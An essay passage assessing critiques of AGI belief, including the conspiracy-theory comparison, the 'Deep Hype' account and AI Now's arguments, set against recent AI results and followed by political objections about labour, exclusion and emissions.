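Other critics say belief in AGI has too little evidence behind it. In "How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time" (October 2025), Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* compared AGI with a conspiracy theory because of how the belief survives. He wrote that believers expect AGI to transform everything, adjust their claims when predictions fail, and feel they have seen a truth other people are missing.

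Some of the history fits the comparison, such as Goertzel's confidence in Webmind's machine after the company collapsed, and the decades of forecasts that kept putting human-level AI about 20 years away. The machines of 2026 fit it less well. A conspiracy theorist has to explain why the best evidence is missing, whereas a believer in AGI can point to a computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, or to a model that mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. Although these results don't show that AGI exists, they show that one family of methods keeps extending to new kinds of work, which believers predicted and many sceptics denied.

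*Deep Hype* gives a more detailed account of how such a belief could last without proof. Ordinary hype is brief, but "deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come or how it will make money, and each of these gaps leaves room for a hopeful story. Venture capitalists gain from this because they look for companies with no profits yet and a small chance of enormous growth, and some openly encourage founders to overpromise.

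*Deep Hype* makes a testable claim that AGI is an "ever-receding" horizon, which lets its promoters escape short-term accountability. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis said AGI would begin to happen in 2030, and he has since moved his date closer. Shane Legg has kept to his date, which is nearly here. If these dates pass and the forecasters simply choose new ones, *Deep Hype* will look right. But it draws on statements by prominent promoters of AGI without comparing them with similar promises that failed to raise money, so it can't show how much of the investment such promises caused.

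Hanna and Bender are more concerned with what the promise of AGI lets people avoid now. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that AGI is more likely than human cooperation to solve climate change, so the world should build the data centres despite their emissions. Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, as though this would meet their needs. Hanna and Bender also link the promise of AGI to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate later removed by 99 votes to 1. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a machine that will eventually solve every problem can be used to justify almost any harm or expense now.

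The technical arguments in these critiques have held up poorly. AI Now cited scholars who held that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. But no published solution to the Navier–Stokes problem existed for a model to remix. AI Now also cited the AAAI's 2025 survey, in which 84% of respondents considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI. The respondents may yet be right, since developers now add reinforcement learning, stored notes and other software to those networks. But the networks can do much more than most critics expected.

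### Objections that remain if AGI works

The political objections don't depend on whether AGI is possible. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. If that was unfair, building a more capable model would not make it fair. Achieving AGI also would not show that the values in a definition of AGI were right, or that affected communities had any say in them.

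The objection about exclusion is stronger if the few companies pursuing AGI succeed, because they will have decided what an extremely powerful technology is for, and people with no influence over them will find the result harder to ignore. If AGI is impossible, those companies will waste a lot of money, much of it their own.

The strength of the complaint that AGI takes resources from better projects depends on whether AGI succeeds. A general machine that discovered new medicines could make up for the money and talent that narrower medical research had lost to it. Schmidt's argument about the climate is a similar bet. But the data centres produce emissions whether or not AGI arrives, and not everyone who lives with the consequences agreed to the bet.
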